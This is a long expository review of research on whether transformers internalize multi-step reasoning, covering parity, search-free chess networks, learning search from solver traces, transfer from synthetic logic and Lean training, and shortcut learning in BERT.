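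*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) describes a similar problem in arithmetic. When the order of the premises varied during training, language models learned to combine the numbers directly instead of working through the steps. This works for m = 5 + 2 and n = m + 4, because the numbers can be added in any order, but it fails for n = 20 − m, because the 5 and the 2 have to be subtracted.

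One remedy is to keep the network able to write out the steps. Tsilivis and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of full, shortened and empty chains, with a hint indicating how long each answer should be. The network could then answer directly or write out every state, and it was more reliable on unusual inputs when it wrote them out. The mixture also removed the need for a carefully timed schedule.

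### A case with a proof

For parity, Tsilivis and colleagues proved that gradual removal works. The input has d random bits, and the answer is the parity of k of them at unknown positions. If a is the sequence of input bits and any running parities, the network's output at position i is

f(a)_i = σ(Σ_{j≤i} W_ij · a_j),

where the weights W are learned. The function σ is fixed: it equals 0 at even whole numbers and 1 at odd ones, with straight lines in between. In the five-bit example, weights of 1, 0, 1, 1 and 0 solve the problem. The input 1 0 1 1 0 gives a sum of 3, which is odd, so the output is 1.

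The training has k stages, like the three in the earlier table. The theorem applies when the step size is c/d and each stage has T = ⌈Cd⌉ updates and at least C·d³·log(kT/δ) new examples, for some constants c and C. Under these conditions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the network writes every running parity correctly after the first stage, and after the last stage it gives the right answer in one pass for all 2^d possible inputs. This meets the strict definition of internalization from the opening section.

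By contrast, parity is hard for any method that learns only from averages over the examples, which is often taken as a model of how networks train. (If the examples contain no errors, solving a system of linear equations finds the right positions quickly, but networks don't learn that way.)

The proof uses a considerably simplified network with one layer, attention that depends only on token positions, and no softmax, the step that usually turns attention scores into shares. Training also rounds the weights to whole numbers after each stage, although experiments succeeded without rounding.

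The most important simplification is that σ is fixed, so the network already has a perfect way to tell odd totals from even ones, however large, and only has to learn which bits to add. In the counter experiments, the network also had to learn how to take the remainder. Tsilivis and colleagues believe this difference is the main reason the theorem guarantees exact answers on every input while their trained counters failed on unusual ones.

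### Chess without search

Chess is a much larger test of whether a network can replace a search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues took 10 million games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position, which produced 15.3 billion evaluations. They then trained a network with 270 million weights to predict Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after a given move. To play, the network scores each legal move (usually about 30) and picks the one with the highest score, without searching through possible replies.

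The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. Against other programs it reached only 2299, compared with 2713 for Stockfish at the time limit used for the training data. The network can't have played this well mainly by memorizing positions, because almost every game soon reaches a new one.

In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks. Ratings on Lichess are well above those from face-to-face tournaments, and none of these networks has been tested in slow games, where a human opponent has time to calculate.

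Besides the gap to Stockfish, the network had three weaknesses:

- It made occasional tactical mistakes, which other programs may punish more often than people do.
- It saw only the current position, so it couldn't tell when it was about to repeat a position for the third time, which makes the game a draw.
- In winning positions, many moves scored close to 100%, so it sometimes switched between plans without finishing the game.

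The last two come from how Ruoss and colleagues represented the game, rather than from a limit on what a network can compute. To deal with the indecision, they used Stockfish to choose the move when the network's top five moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish also evaluated the position as won, so the player that earned these ratings did use some search.

Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) narrowed the gap with a better design in *Chessformer*. They trained a network of 191 million weights on the search results of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero. The network scored 2466 when it evaluated every legal move and 2374 when it picked a move in a single pass, compared with 2299 on the same scale for the network by Ruoss and colleagues. The single pass used less than a fiftieth of the older network's computation per move.

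Miłosz and colleagues argue that copying a search isn't the best way to train a network to play without one. The search's visit counts are only a rough guide to which move the network should play, and a network playing without search reaches different positions than one playing with it, as in Hex. They trained the network from *Chessformer* further on games it played against itself without search. Its accuracy on tactical puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, but its playing strength hardly changed. Another version, trained only on puzzles, improved even more at puzzles but lost about 260 Elo in games.

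Search can still make a network much stronger. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), one network scored 1,658 Elo without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. That gap probably overstates what a network loses without search, since this one learned to guide a search rather than play alone. But the last tenfold increase in search added 137 Elo.

Unfamiliar versions of the game also exposed a weakness. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network of the same size to copy Stockfish's best moves in ordinary chess, then entered it in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish.

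| Game | Legal moves | Place among six players |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 99.92% | 3rd |
| Chess960 (shuffled starting pieces) | 99.36% | 5th |
| Horde (36 pawns against a normal army) | 95.96% | 6th |

The network had learned enough about how the pieces move to play legally in all three games, but its strategy didn't adapt as well. A searching program can work out good moves from a strange starting position as it does from the usual one. Horde is a less fair comparison, because the opposing program was given the special rules and the network wasn't. On Lichess, the network's rating was about the same in Chess960 as in ordinary chess, perhaps because people also rely on familiar patterns.

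### Is there a shortcut, and can training find it?

These experiments can show whether a network failed because no computation short enough for it exists or because training didn't find one. A short computation always exists for the finite-state machines. A network can combine neighboring steps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which reduces 25 steps to five rounds. Direct training still failed on those machines, so the problem was finding the computation. The same is true of nine-digit multiplication, where the same small model scored 0% or 99% depending on how Deng and colleagues trained it.

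Success with any training method therefore shows that a short computation exists, at least for problems like those in the test. Failure is harder to interpret. The network that couldn't fully internalize 11-digit multiplication may have been too small, or a slower training schedule might have worked. In chess, Ruoss and colleagues found that going from 16 to 32 layers didn't help when the total number of weights stayed the same, but they couldn't say whether a larger network or a new design would close the gap to Stockfish.

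We have better reason to doubt that graph coloring has a shortcut. The problem is NP-complete, and no known algorithm solves every large case without an enormous amount of work. A network might still learn to color small or easy graphs in one pass, but on hard ones it will probably need to try colors, find conflicts and change its earlier choices.

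## Why can some searches not be taught by showing their steps?

A search is hard to teach from written examples when the model can't easily work out from the text so far whether a guess has failed and what to try next. The model may then copy how each step looks, including the line that rejects a guess, without making the comparison that justifies the rejection. A derivation such as long multiplication is easier to learn because each line follows from the ones above it. A search also contains guesses, so the model has to detect contradictions, track what it has tried and return to earlier choices.

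In *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought*, Patel (2026) wrote programs that solve nine kinds of puzzle and trained a language model on the programs' steps. The model learned some kinds almost perfectly and others hardly at all. But the failure is less general than the title suggests, because another team taught the same model one of the harder searches by writing out the steps differently.

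### Nine kinds of puzzle

The puzzles came from a 2026 contest to improve the reasoning of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, an NVIDIA language model with 30 billion weights. According to NVIDIA's *Lessons From the Leaderboard*, contestants could submit only an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies a fixed model, and the model couldn't run other programs during the evaluation. It could use at most 7,680 tokens for its reasoning and answer combined.

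For each kind of puzzle, Patel wrote a solver that found the hidden rule and applied it. The solvers then output their steps in words for new, randomly generated puzzles, and Patel fine-tuned the model on this text. The contest's test puzzles came from the same generators as its training puzzles, so an unfamiliar kind of puzzle can't explain a low score.

| Puzzle | Solver | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
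| Roman numerals, unit conversion, falling objects (three kinds) | 100% | about 100% |
| Substitution cipher with a known vocabulary | 100% | about 99% |
| Equations with a hidden operation | 95% | 83% |
| The same, but no example shows the operation | 21% | 18% |
| Hidden rule for changing eight-bit strings | 99% | 68% |
| Equations with symbols for digits | 71% | 1–7% |
| The same, but no example shows the operation | 59% | 2% |

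In the symbol puzzles, known as cryptarithms, each example is an equation with a symbol in place of every digit. The operation is hidden too, and in some puzzles the numbers are written backwards. Because the symbols are random, the solver has to guess what they stand for, test the guess against all the examples and backtrack when it conflicts with any of them. The solver answers only 71% of the puzzles, mainly because the examples often allow more than one answer.

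Patel tried eleven ways of writing out this search, followed by reinforcement learning and self-training, but the model never got more than 7% right. The share of attempts that ran out of tokens varied from 1% to 87% without affecting accuracy, so running out of tokens can't be the whole explanation.

### A match that the model rejected

In one solution, the model was testing whether an equation could be a multiplication. One number and the result both ended in 4, so the model needed a digit whose product with 4 also ends in 4. It listed several products and correctly wrote that 6 × 4 ends in 4. On the same line, it concluded "none matches" and ruled out multiplication, even though that was the right operation.

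Patel checked 7,566 lines from 100 of the model's solutions. Depending on the kind of line, the arithmetic was right on 97% to 100% of lines, but the conclusion followed from it on only 16% to 57%. The most common kind listed products and then rejected a candidate. All 390 of these lines had correct arithmetic, but the rejection was correct on only 35%.

Patel's explanation is that the training text used the phrase "none matches" only where it was true, so the model learned to end a line with it without learning to compare the numbers. The mistake became visible only when the model wrote its own solutions.

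This is a form of exposure bias. During training, a model predicts each token from the correct text before it, even where it would have written something else. In use, it continues from its own output, including its mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell analyzed the same mismatch in networks that imitate a teacher's actions. The mismatch is especially harmful in a search, because a model that has ruled out the right operation has only wrong ones left to try. The solver never makes that mistake, so its text contains no examples of recovering from it.

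Patel saw an extreme case with training text that began differently from the model's usual reasoning. Given the correct beginning, the model predicted this text with 92% to 95% accuracy. When it wrote freely, it never used the new format, because it started with its usual opening word and continued as usual.

But exposure bias doesn't explain the first mistake very well, because everything before it was correct. The first false line typically came about 550 tokens into a solution. Small training sets may be part of the reason. Patel's fine-tuning runs on the symbol puzzles used only about 700 to 3,700 examples, each at least twice, and the training loss fell almost to zero. The model may have memorized these examples instead of learning to make the comparison.

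### Removing the search, or using the model's own

To test whether the search was the obstacle, Patel added some or all of the key (which digit each symbol stood for) to the question and fine-tuned the model on each version.

| Key in the question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| Half | 5% |
| All | 57% |

With the full key, the model only has to translate the symbols, work out the operation and calculate. The large improvement is good evidence that finding the key was the main difficulty, even though the test had only 42 puzzles. But the full key also makes the solution much shorter, so the improvement doesn't show that the search can't be taught.

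The second experiment used the eight-bit puzzles, where the hidden rule combines up to three shifted or rotated copies of the input, such as by outputting 1 wherever exactly one of two copies has a 1. Patel's hand-written explanations left the model's accuracy at about 5%, because they stated the rule without showing how to find it. Patel then took a version of the model that scored 53% and trained it on its own correct solutions, as in STaR. Accuracy rose to 66% after one round and 68% after two, and the share of attempts that ran out of tokens fell from 18.6% to 0.2%.

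Patel concludes that the model learned from these solutions because they contained searches it could already carry out. *BODHI* (2026) reports a related difference between training methods. It placed models at dead ends from which they could reach the goal only by undoing their last move. A version of Qwen3-8B trained to imitate solutions gave that move an average probability of 0.7%. A version trained by reinforcement learning gave it 15.4%, so even that version usually failed to turn back.

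Self-training didn't help with the symbol puzzles, where the model almost never produced a correct solution to learn from.

Patel also fine-tuned three other models, with 3 to 21 billion weights, on the same symbol puzzles. None solved more than 4%. Two larger models tried 20 puzzles each without fine-tuning. DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion weights, solved one, and a 120-billion-weight Nemotron model ran out of tokens on every puzzle. Twenty puzzles are too few for a precise estimate, and Nemotron's result may reflect the token limit more than the model's ability. Patel worked alone and ran each training setup only once, always with small adapters. Training all of a model's weights, or allowing longer solutions, might have changed the results.

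### A search that the same model learned

Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues entered the same contest and had much more success with the eight-bit puzzles (*Teaching LLMs String Matching, Backtracking, and Error Recovery*, 2026). They also fine-tuned Nemotron on searches written out by a solver, including the dead ends. Their model solved 96.1% of 1,602 puzzles. On the hardest rules, which combine three copies of the input, it solved 93.8%, compared with 50.3% for Patel's. So a model can learn a search from a program's written steps, at least for these puzzles.

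The main difference is how the solver looks for the rule. Each output bit depends on a few of 22 possible inputs, such as "the bit two places to the left". The solver compares cases in which the output differs, since at least one of the inputs that also differ must be responsible. Suppose the comparisons produce three clues:

- A matters.
- A or B matters.
- B or C matters.

The solver keeps A, which also satisfies the second clue. It then tries B, which appears in more clues than C, and writes a table of outputs for each combination of A and B. Suppose two rows have A = 1 and B = 0, but one has output 0 and the other has output 1. Then A and B can't determine the output, so the solver drops B and tries C. If the table for A and C has no conflicts, the solver can read the answer directly from it without having to name the logical operation.

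In this format, the model writes its rejection directly below the two rows that justify it. After each guess, the text also repeats the current choices and the clues still to be satisfied, so the model doesn't have to retrieve them from much earlier. The model writes each bit as a separate token, which makes the rows easier to compare.

Agnihotri and colleagues also left the checker's tables out of the training loss, so the model was trained to make guesses and respond to conflicts but not to predict the tables. Since the contest didn't allow outside programs, the model presumably had to write the tables itself when tested. The two projects differ in so many ways that the comparison doesn't show which change mattered most.

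This search was also usually short. The model never backtracked in 1,295 of the 1,574 solutions that Agnihotri and colleagues counted, because the most common input in the clues was usually a good first guess. It backtracked more than five times in 83 of them. Longer searches hit the token limit, which caused 30 of the model's 62 failures.

### Keeping track of a long search

In principle, any search program can be written out so that each line follows from the ones above, as long as the text records which guesses are still open. Patel's claim that no such text exists for the symbol puzzles is true only if the text has to be short or avoid guessing. Deduction without guessing solved 1 of 659 puzzles, while a complete search may have to consider about 50 billion combinations of digits and operations. The practical question is whether a model can follow a search that fits into the space available.

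In *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) found two reasons why models lose track. They trained small transformers on records of searches in which a separate program detected contradictions, so the models only had to choose the next guess or go back.

The first problem is that the necessary facts may be scattered through the text. A model that finds each fact 99% of the time finds all of them 96% of the time if there are four, but only 53% of the time if there are 64. Accuracy in a simple tree-search task fell roughly this way. Listing the relevant facts again at each step solved the problem.

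The second problem is that the model may decide whether to go back based on how it reached a position. That decision should depend only on the current position, but Phua and colleagues found that their models could decide differently in identical positions depending on the steps that led there. Repeating the facts didn't prevent this, but blocking the model's access to earlier steps did. The model could still see the original problem and a full description of the current position.

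Language models have similar trouble with long searches. *LongReasonArena* (2025) tested QwQ, a reasoning model, on finding words in a grid of letters, which needs backtracking but no arithmetic. The model struggled once the search was 20 steps deep. On a separate number task, its mistakes came from failing to find information it had already written down, not from bad arithmetic.

Other methods remove finished parts of the search from the text. In *PENCIL* (2025), the model erases the steps of a branch once it has the result. On one kind of logic problem with ten variables, the longest text shrank from 151,661 tokens to 649. In *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), a separate program cuts the text back to an earlier point and adds a short note about what went wrong. The model also needs training examples with these notes, because learning when to go back doesn't teach it how to continue afterwards.

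### What earlier models learned from search traces

In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a model from scratch on written searches for Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 5 and 8 and a target of 40, one solution is 8 × 5 × (3 − 2). The training data contained 500,000 searches, only 57% of which were successful. The model solved 51.3% of new problems, compared with 25.7% for a model trained only on correct solutions. After further training on its own results, it also solved some problems that none of the search programs that generated the training data could solve.

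These searches were much shorter than a full search for a symbol puzzle. Gandhi and colleagues used four numbers because searches with five could take 60,000 tokens. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) notes that they also used heuristics to shorten the searches, which then solved fewer problems.

*To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of training data again, but let the model trained on solutions make several attempts, with total computation held equal. On Countdown, this model did better than the one trained to backtrack, which had copied the inefficient order of its teacher's search. Leaving one step out of the written searches closed most of the gap. On hard Sudoku puzzles, the backtracking model did better. Reinforcement learning consistently improved the backtracking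 models but had mixed effects on the models trained on solutions.

Long traces don't always lead to errors. In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained models on A\*, an algorithm that finds the shortest path through a maze. At each step, A\* explores the cell with the lowest total of steps taken so far and estimated steps remaining. The training text gave both numbers for every cell. This made the search as predictable as a derivation, because the model could always work out the next token from the preceding text. On more than 90% of test mazes, it reproduced thousands of tokens without a mistake.

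Lehnert and colleagues then trained a model on its own shorter searches for Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The resulting model, Searchformer, solved 93.7% of new puzzles optimally, with up to 26.8% fewer search steps than the original algorithm. *Dualformer* (2024) randomly removed parts of the search during training, so the model could either write out a search or give its plan directly.

However, success after this kind of training doesn't prove that the model uses the search. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models on mazes and checked every step the models wrote. They also trained a model on mazes paired with traces from other mazes.

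| Training data | Mazes solved | Solutions with a valid search |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | – |
| Correct searches and solutions | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Searches from other mazes and correct solutions | 83.3% | 0% |

The second model usually followed the algorithm on mazes like those in training. But the third, whose searches had nothing to do with the maze, did slightly better. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that a consistent format matters more than correct content, although this doesn't explain how the irrelevant text helps. In a separate experiment, they tested a model on mazes that needed longer searches than any in its training data. It solved only 16.2% of the mazes that needed the longest searches, and barely half of those solutions came with a valid search.

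A separate checker avoids some of this uncertainty. *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error* (2025) taught a model simple Sudoku rules and combined them with guessing, backtracking and a program that checks each attempt, achieving nearly perfect accuracy.

### Memorizing the candidates

The contest's winning team found a way to solve the symbol puzzles without writing out most of the search. Before training, it went through all possible two-digit numbers and 22 operations, and grouped the equations by their pattern of repeated symbols. Patel describes the resulting catalogue of 4,205 patterns, each with a list of possible operations and digits.

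In the pattern AB ? CC = CDD, different letters stand for different digits. If the operation is addition, the result is less than 200, so C must be 1 and the only solution is 89 + 11 = 100. Ordinary multiplication has no solutions. A model that has memorized these facts doesn't need to try thousands of combinations.

The team trained Nemotron to recall the list for each equation in a puzzle. The model starts with the equation that has the fewest candidates and checks them against the other equations, backtracking if the same symbol would have to stand for two digits. It still searches, but the search is short. The team used a similar catalogue of 5,238 rule sequences for the eight-bit puzzles.

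The winning entry scored 0.92 across all the puzzles, while Patel's scored about 0.85, which was also the median. NVIDIA reports that the second- and third-placed teams also separated what the model should memorize from what it should work out. The approach depends on a manageable number of patterns, and puzzles with longer numbers would need a much larger catalogue.

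## Does training on formal proofs help where there is no checker?

Training on formal proofs can help on problems that no program checks, but not reliably. Language models trained on computer-generated logic have gained up to nine points on tests of logic and a few points on ordinary math and code. There is less evidence so far that training on Lean proofs helps. High scores on proofs like those in the training data don't prove that the training helps elsewhere, because a network can get nearly all of them right without reasoning.

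### Training on invented deductions

Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2024) wrote a program that builds random deductions out of logical formulas and translates them into English (*Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus*). The content is meaningless, such as "if a Foo star exists, then a Bar star exists", so that a model can't answer from what it knows about the world. Each example gives some facts and a hypothesis, and the model learns to write the steps, up to eight, that settle the hypothesis. Many examples also contain distractors. If the proof uses the rule "F implies H", a distractor might be "F and G together imply H", which is useless unless G is also known.

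They trained two Llama 3.1 models on 100,000 of these examples, a tiny amount of text compared with the models' original training data, and then tested both on 31 existing benchmarks.

| Benchmarks | 8B model before | 8B model after | 70B model before | 70B model after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 42.8 | 52.2 | 57.4 | 66.1 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 65.4 | 70.7 | 73.7 | 76.1 |
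| Math | 39.6 | 43.2 | 60.0 | 63.3 |
| Code | 35.4 | 38.0 | 46.2 | 52.4 |
| Other (common sense, science, reading) | 60.7 | 61.5 | 67.7 | 68.5 |

The results in the last row barely changed, probably because many of those questions test knowledge, which invented facts can't supply. Training on invented facts with an ordinary method even made the models worse, so Morishita and colleagues used a method that penalizes large changes to the original weights.

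Could the models simply have learned how to lay out an answer? Most of the benchmark prompts included five worked examples, which show the expected format to the trained and untrained models alike. Morishita and colleagues also trained the same models on older collections of synthetic logic. One of these, PARARULE-Plus, raised the 70B model's overall average only from 60.0 to 60.4, compared with 64.4 for the new collection. So practice at writing deductions isn't enough by itself. (Code is an exception: PARARULE-Plus produced about half of the gain there.)

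It is less clear which part of the training helped. When Morishita and colleagues cut the deductions to a single step, the 8B model still scored 43.1 on math, and none of their other changes brought it below 42.8. The improvement in math therefore doesn't seem to come from practice at long proofs. Logic scores depended more on the design, falling by 2.3 points without distractors and 1.8 points with only two inference rules.

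In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a small network on 2.5 billion tokens of symbolic derivations, then on about 100 billion tokens of English. Between the two stages, they removed the layers that connect the network to particular symbols, so familiarity with the notation couldn't carry over. The network averaged 87.4% on 17 simple language tasks, compared with 77.3% for one trained only on English. Starting with nested brackets instead of derivations gave 80.3%, and starting with sorting and set operations gave 76.8%.

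These were tasks such as forming words and reading short passages, so the results don't show better reasoning in general. Cheng and colleagues also kept only tasks on which at least one of the networks with symbolic training reached 80%, which may favor those networks over the English-only one.

### From logic puzzles to competition mathematics

Reinforcement learning needs only a program that can check the final answer, and such a program is easy to write for logic puzzles. *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. In one of them, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. If Zoey were a knight, Oliver would be a knave. Both halves of his statement would then be false, which would make the whole statement true, and a knave can't make a true statement.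 So Zoey is a knave and Oliver is a knight.

Xie and colleagues trained a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights on fewer than 5,000 such puzzles. Its score rose by 125% on AIME, a hard high-school competition, and by 38% on the easier AMC. These gains are relative, so they can look large when the starting score is low. A rise from 4% to 9%, for example, would be a gain of 125%.

A model trained with random rewards would have been a useful comparison. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes an earlier finding that Qwen2.5-Math models got much better at math even when the rewards were random or wrong. Xie and colleagues started from a general Qwen2.5 model, so the same may not have happened there, but the finding is a reason for caution.

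Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) ran a more informative test in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*. They took OLMo3-7B, which had already learned mathematics but had not been through reinforcement learning, and trained it further on only four kinds of grid puzzle. They then counted how many of 100 very hard olympiad-style problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts.

| Training on puzzles | Math problems solved |
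|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Imitating a stronger model's correct solutions | 23% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 29% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning with a bonus for unusual correct solutions | 36% |

A model can improve on its first attempt just by settling on an approach it already used some of the time. Solving more problems within 32 attempts is better evidence that the model can now solve problems it couldn't before.

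Before this training, the model almost never proposed a tentative idea or abandoned one when working on the math problems. Imitation introduced both habits. Ordinary reinforcement learning then cut the first by 70% and the second by 80%, and made chains of calculation and checking longer. Maniparambil and colleagues added the bonus to preserve both habits.

Some of the gain from imitation may have little to do with puzzles, since the examples came from a stronger model and also taught OLMo3 to write much longer solutions. The effect was also smaller on 123 problems from another competition, where adding reinforcement learning with the bonus solved about four more problems than imitation alone.

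Other studies differ on how common such transfer is. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that training on logic tasks improved scores on pattern recognition by 13.3% and on graph problems by 9.1%. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* tested more than 20 models tuned for reasoning and found that most models that did well in math had not transferred their gains to other subjects.

### Gains that come from the answer format

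Benchmark programs usually search a model's text for its answer, and they may look in only one place. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives an example in which two models choose the same correct option. The original model writes "The correct answer is B", while the version trained on math puts B in the answer box conventional in math problems. If a program reads only the box, it marks the original model wrong.

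Lyu scored the same outputs again with a program that accepts either form. If g is the gain that the usual program reports and g′ is the gain under the fairer one, the share due to format is

(g − g′) / g.

On one set of science questions, format accounted for 68% of the reported 30.6-point gain, leaving 9.8 points. Format's share of the gain was 82% across four pairs of 7-billion-weight models and three multiple-choice benchmarks, but almost zero for a pair of 32-billion-weight models.

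Lyu's finding doesn't refute the puzzle results, because it comes from models trained on math and tested on multiple-choice questions. On ordinary math problems, both models in each pair already used the box. But the finding shows that a gain in an unfamiliar subject needs this check, which takes little work because the outputs already exist.

Morishita and colleagues tested a 70B model on BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks, and had it answer without writing out its reasoning. Before training, it scored 60.4 with three worked examples and 6.5 with none. A gap that large suggests that, without examples, the model often failed to give its answer in the expected form. Its improvement after training from 6.5 to 11.4 without examples is therefore weak evidence of better reasoning, and the improvement from 60.4 to 65.4 with examples is stronger evidence.

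### Does practice in Lean improve informal proofs?

The closest test of Lean training is *FATE* (2025), a set of benchmarks in advanced algebra. The models tested usually wrote an ordinary proof before translating it into Lean, so experts could grade the two separately. DeepSeek's Lean prover and its general reasoning model, R1, make a convenient comparison because they were built from the same base model.

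| Model | Correct informal proofs, harder set | Correct informal proofs, hardest set |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 39% | 9% |

The prover's informal proofs were about as good as those of DeepSeek-V3, a general model from the same family without the specialized Lean training. When an argument failed, R1 could sometimes find and fix the flaw, while the prover tended to start over or reword the argument without changing its logic.

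This is evidence that one way of training on Lean did little to improve informal proofs. It doesn't show that Lean proofs are bad training data, since the prover was trained to write formal proofs, while R1's training included much reasoning in ordinary language. The models were also trying to produce Lean code, and R1 did better at informal proofs when it wasn't asked for a formal one.

A formal reasoner can help with an informal question if a program translates the question first. The system in *Let's Reason Formally* (2025) turns a question such as "what is x?" into a statement that a suitable x exists, passes it to a formal-language reasoner, and extracts the answer. It scored 89.8% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, beating a model that used only ordinary language.

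### Correct labels and the wrong method

A training set can teach the wrong method even if every label is correct. Suppose A is true and the question is whether C follows. A program picks at random from the six possible rules of the form "X implies Y" connecting A, B and C, and labels the problem correctly. C follows if the rules include A → C, or both A → B and B → C.

| Number of rules | Possible problems | Problems in which C follows | Share |
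|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| 3 | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| 4 | 15 | 13 | 87% |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 100% |

A network could ignore the content of the rules and answer "yes" whenever there are at least three rules. If all five sizes are equally common, it will be right 79% of the time. This shortcut works even though every label is correct, because more rules give more ways to reach C.

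In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) found this kind of shortcut in BERT, a Google language model from 2018. Their problems had up to 30 statements, up to 120 rules and proofs of up to six steps, and BERT had to answer only whether a given statement followed. They generated the problems with two programs. One chose facts and rules at random and worked out what followed. The other first decided which statements would be true, then chose facts and rules consistent with that. Either program could produce any problem within these size limits.

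| Training problems | Test problems | 1 step | 3 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Truth first | 99.8% | 96.0% | 57.3% |
| Truth first | Truth first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Truth first | Rules first | 66.9% | 54.2% | 69.2% |

Training on both kinds of problem made BERT nearly perfect on both. On six-step problems from a third generator that tended to allow more alternative proofs, its accuracy fell to 55.2%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

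Zhang and colleagues set BERT's weights by hand so that each layer carried out one step of deduction, and this version solved every problem needing up to ten steps. BERT could therefore perform a correct computation, but ordinary training did not find it, as with the parity and multiplication networks.

BERT had instead learned, in part, to count rules. In the rules-first data, the statement followed in 49.9% of problems with 38 rules but in 92.7% of problems with 80. Zhang and colleagues built a new training set in which the answer was "yes" half the time at every count up to 80. Accuracy on six-step truth-first problems rose from 57.3% to 68.1%, so the shortcut had caused some of the errors, but removing it left many others.

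Other shortcuts remain, such as the number of facts or the average length of a rule, and combinations of them are even more revealing. If the answer is "yes" with probability p for problems that share some feature, the generator has to produce about

1 / (2(1 − p))

times as many problems to yield a balanced set of the original size. For one combination of three features p was 0.991, which means more than 55 times as many.

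BERT is small by current standards, and it learned only from yes-or-no answers. A network trained on written steps is less able to rely on counting rules, because it has to predict each step as well. But it can also learn to write steps without doing the reasoning they describe, as Patel's model did when it wrote "none matches" next to a match. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) describes a model that put Python code in nearly every answer without working through the code to get the result.

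### Tests that expose a shortcut

A proof checker verifies each example separately, which doesn't show whether the training set as a whole rewards the right method. It does so only if it contains enough problems on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, and a good test needs such problems too. A new generator often produces them by accident, as happened with the truth-first problems.

Adding irrelevant facts and rules deliberately creates cases where a shortcut such as counting rules fails. In the small example, adding C → A and C → B to the single rule B → C makes three rules. C still doesn't follow from A, but a network that counts rules will change its answer to "yes".

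Longer problems are a common test, but the results are harder to interpret. The *Logic-RL* model trained on puzzles with three to seven people, and its accuracy on eight-person puzzles rose from 1% to 67%. It can't have memorized those puzzles. However, it solved 99% of the three-person puzzles, and the drop from 99% to 67% could mean either that it relied on shortcuts or that it used a sound method but made more mistakes in longer solutions.

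Small changes to familiar problems avoid that ambiguity, because the difficulty stays about the same. Xie and colleagues reordered the statements in training puzzles or replaced one of them, and calculated

memorization = accuracy × (1 − share of solved puzzles still solved after the change).

A model that solves 90% of its training puzzles and still solves 80% of those after the change scores 0.18. Imitating selected correct solutions raised this score quickly but improved accuracy on new puzzles only slightly. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy much more, with little or no increase in memorization. A change like this can also be used in training. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reports that shortcuts disappeared when an answer had to remain correct on a disguised version of the same problem.

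Renaming symbols is the equivalent test for Lean. *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers* (2026) replaces the familiar names in the Natural Number Game, a series of exercises that build up arithmetic from axioms. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o did worse on the renamed version. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did about as well as before, although all the models took longer. DeepSeek's prover therefore wasn't relying on familiar names, yet its skill at formal proof had not made its informal algebra any better than DeepSeek-V3's.

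A more drastic version replaces the whole proof language. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) uses a newly invented one, so that models can't rely on proofs they have seen. The models had severe trouble writing in its exact syntax, so it is hard to tell whether their failures were failures of logic.

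## Does human skill become automatic in the same way?

Human skill becomes automatic in a partly similar way. People who practice a task start to recall answers they used to work out, and like trained networks, they often do worse when the task changes. But people can usually still use the slow method, whereas a network that has learned to skip the steps may have lost it. Psychologists still disagree about whether practice replaces the slow method at all, even for a task as simple as counting through the alphabet.

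### Early theories of skill

Tsilivis and colleagues compare internalization to learning to drive. A learner first studies each pedal and each movement of the wheel, and later drives without thinking about them. Paul Fitts and Michael Posner divided this kind of learning into three stages in *Human Performance* (1967). In the cognitive stage, the learner works out what to do, often by following instructions. In the associative stage, the learner links the actions together and makes fewer mistakes. In the autonomous stage, the actions need so little attention that the learner can hold a conversation while driving. These stages describe the change well but don't explain its cause.

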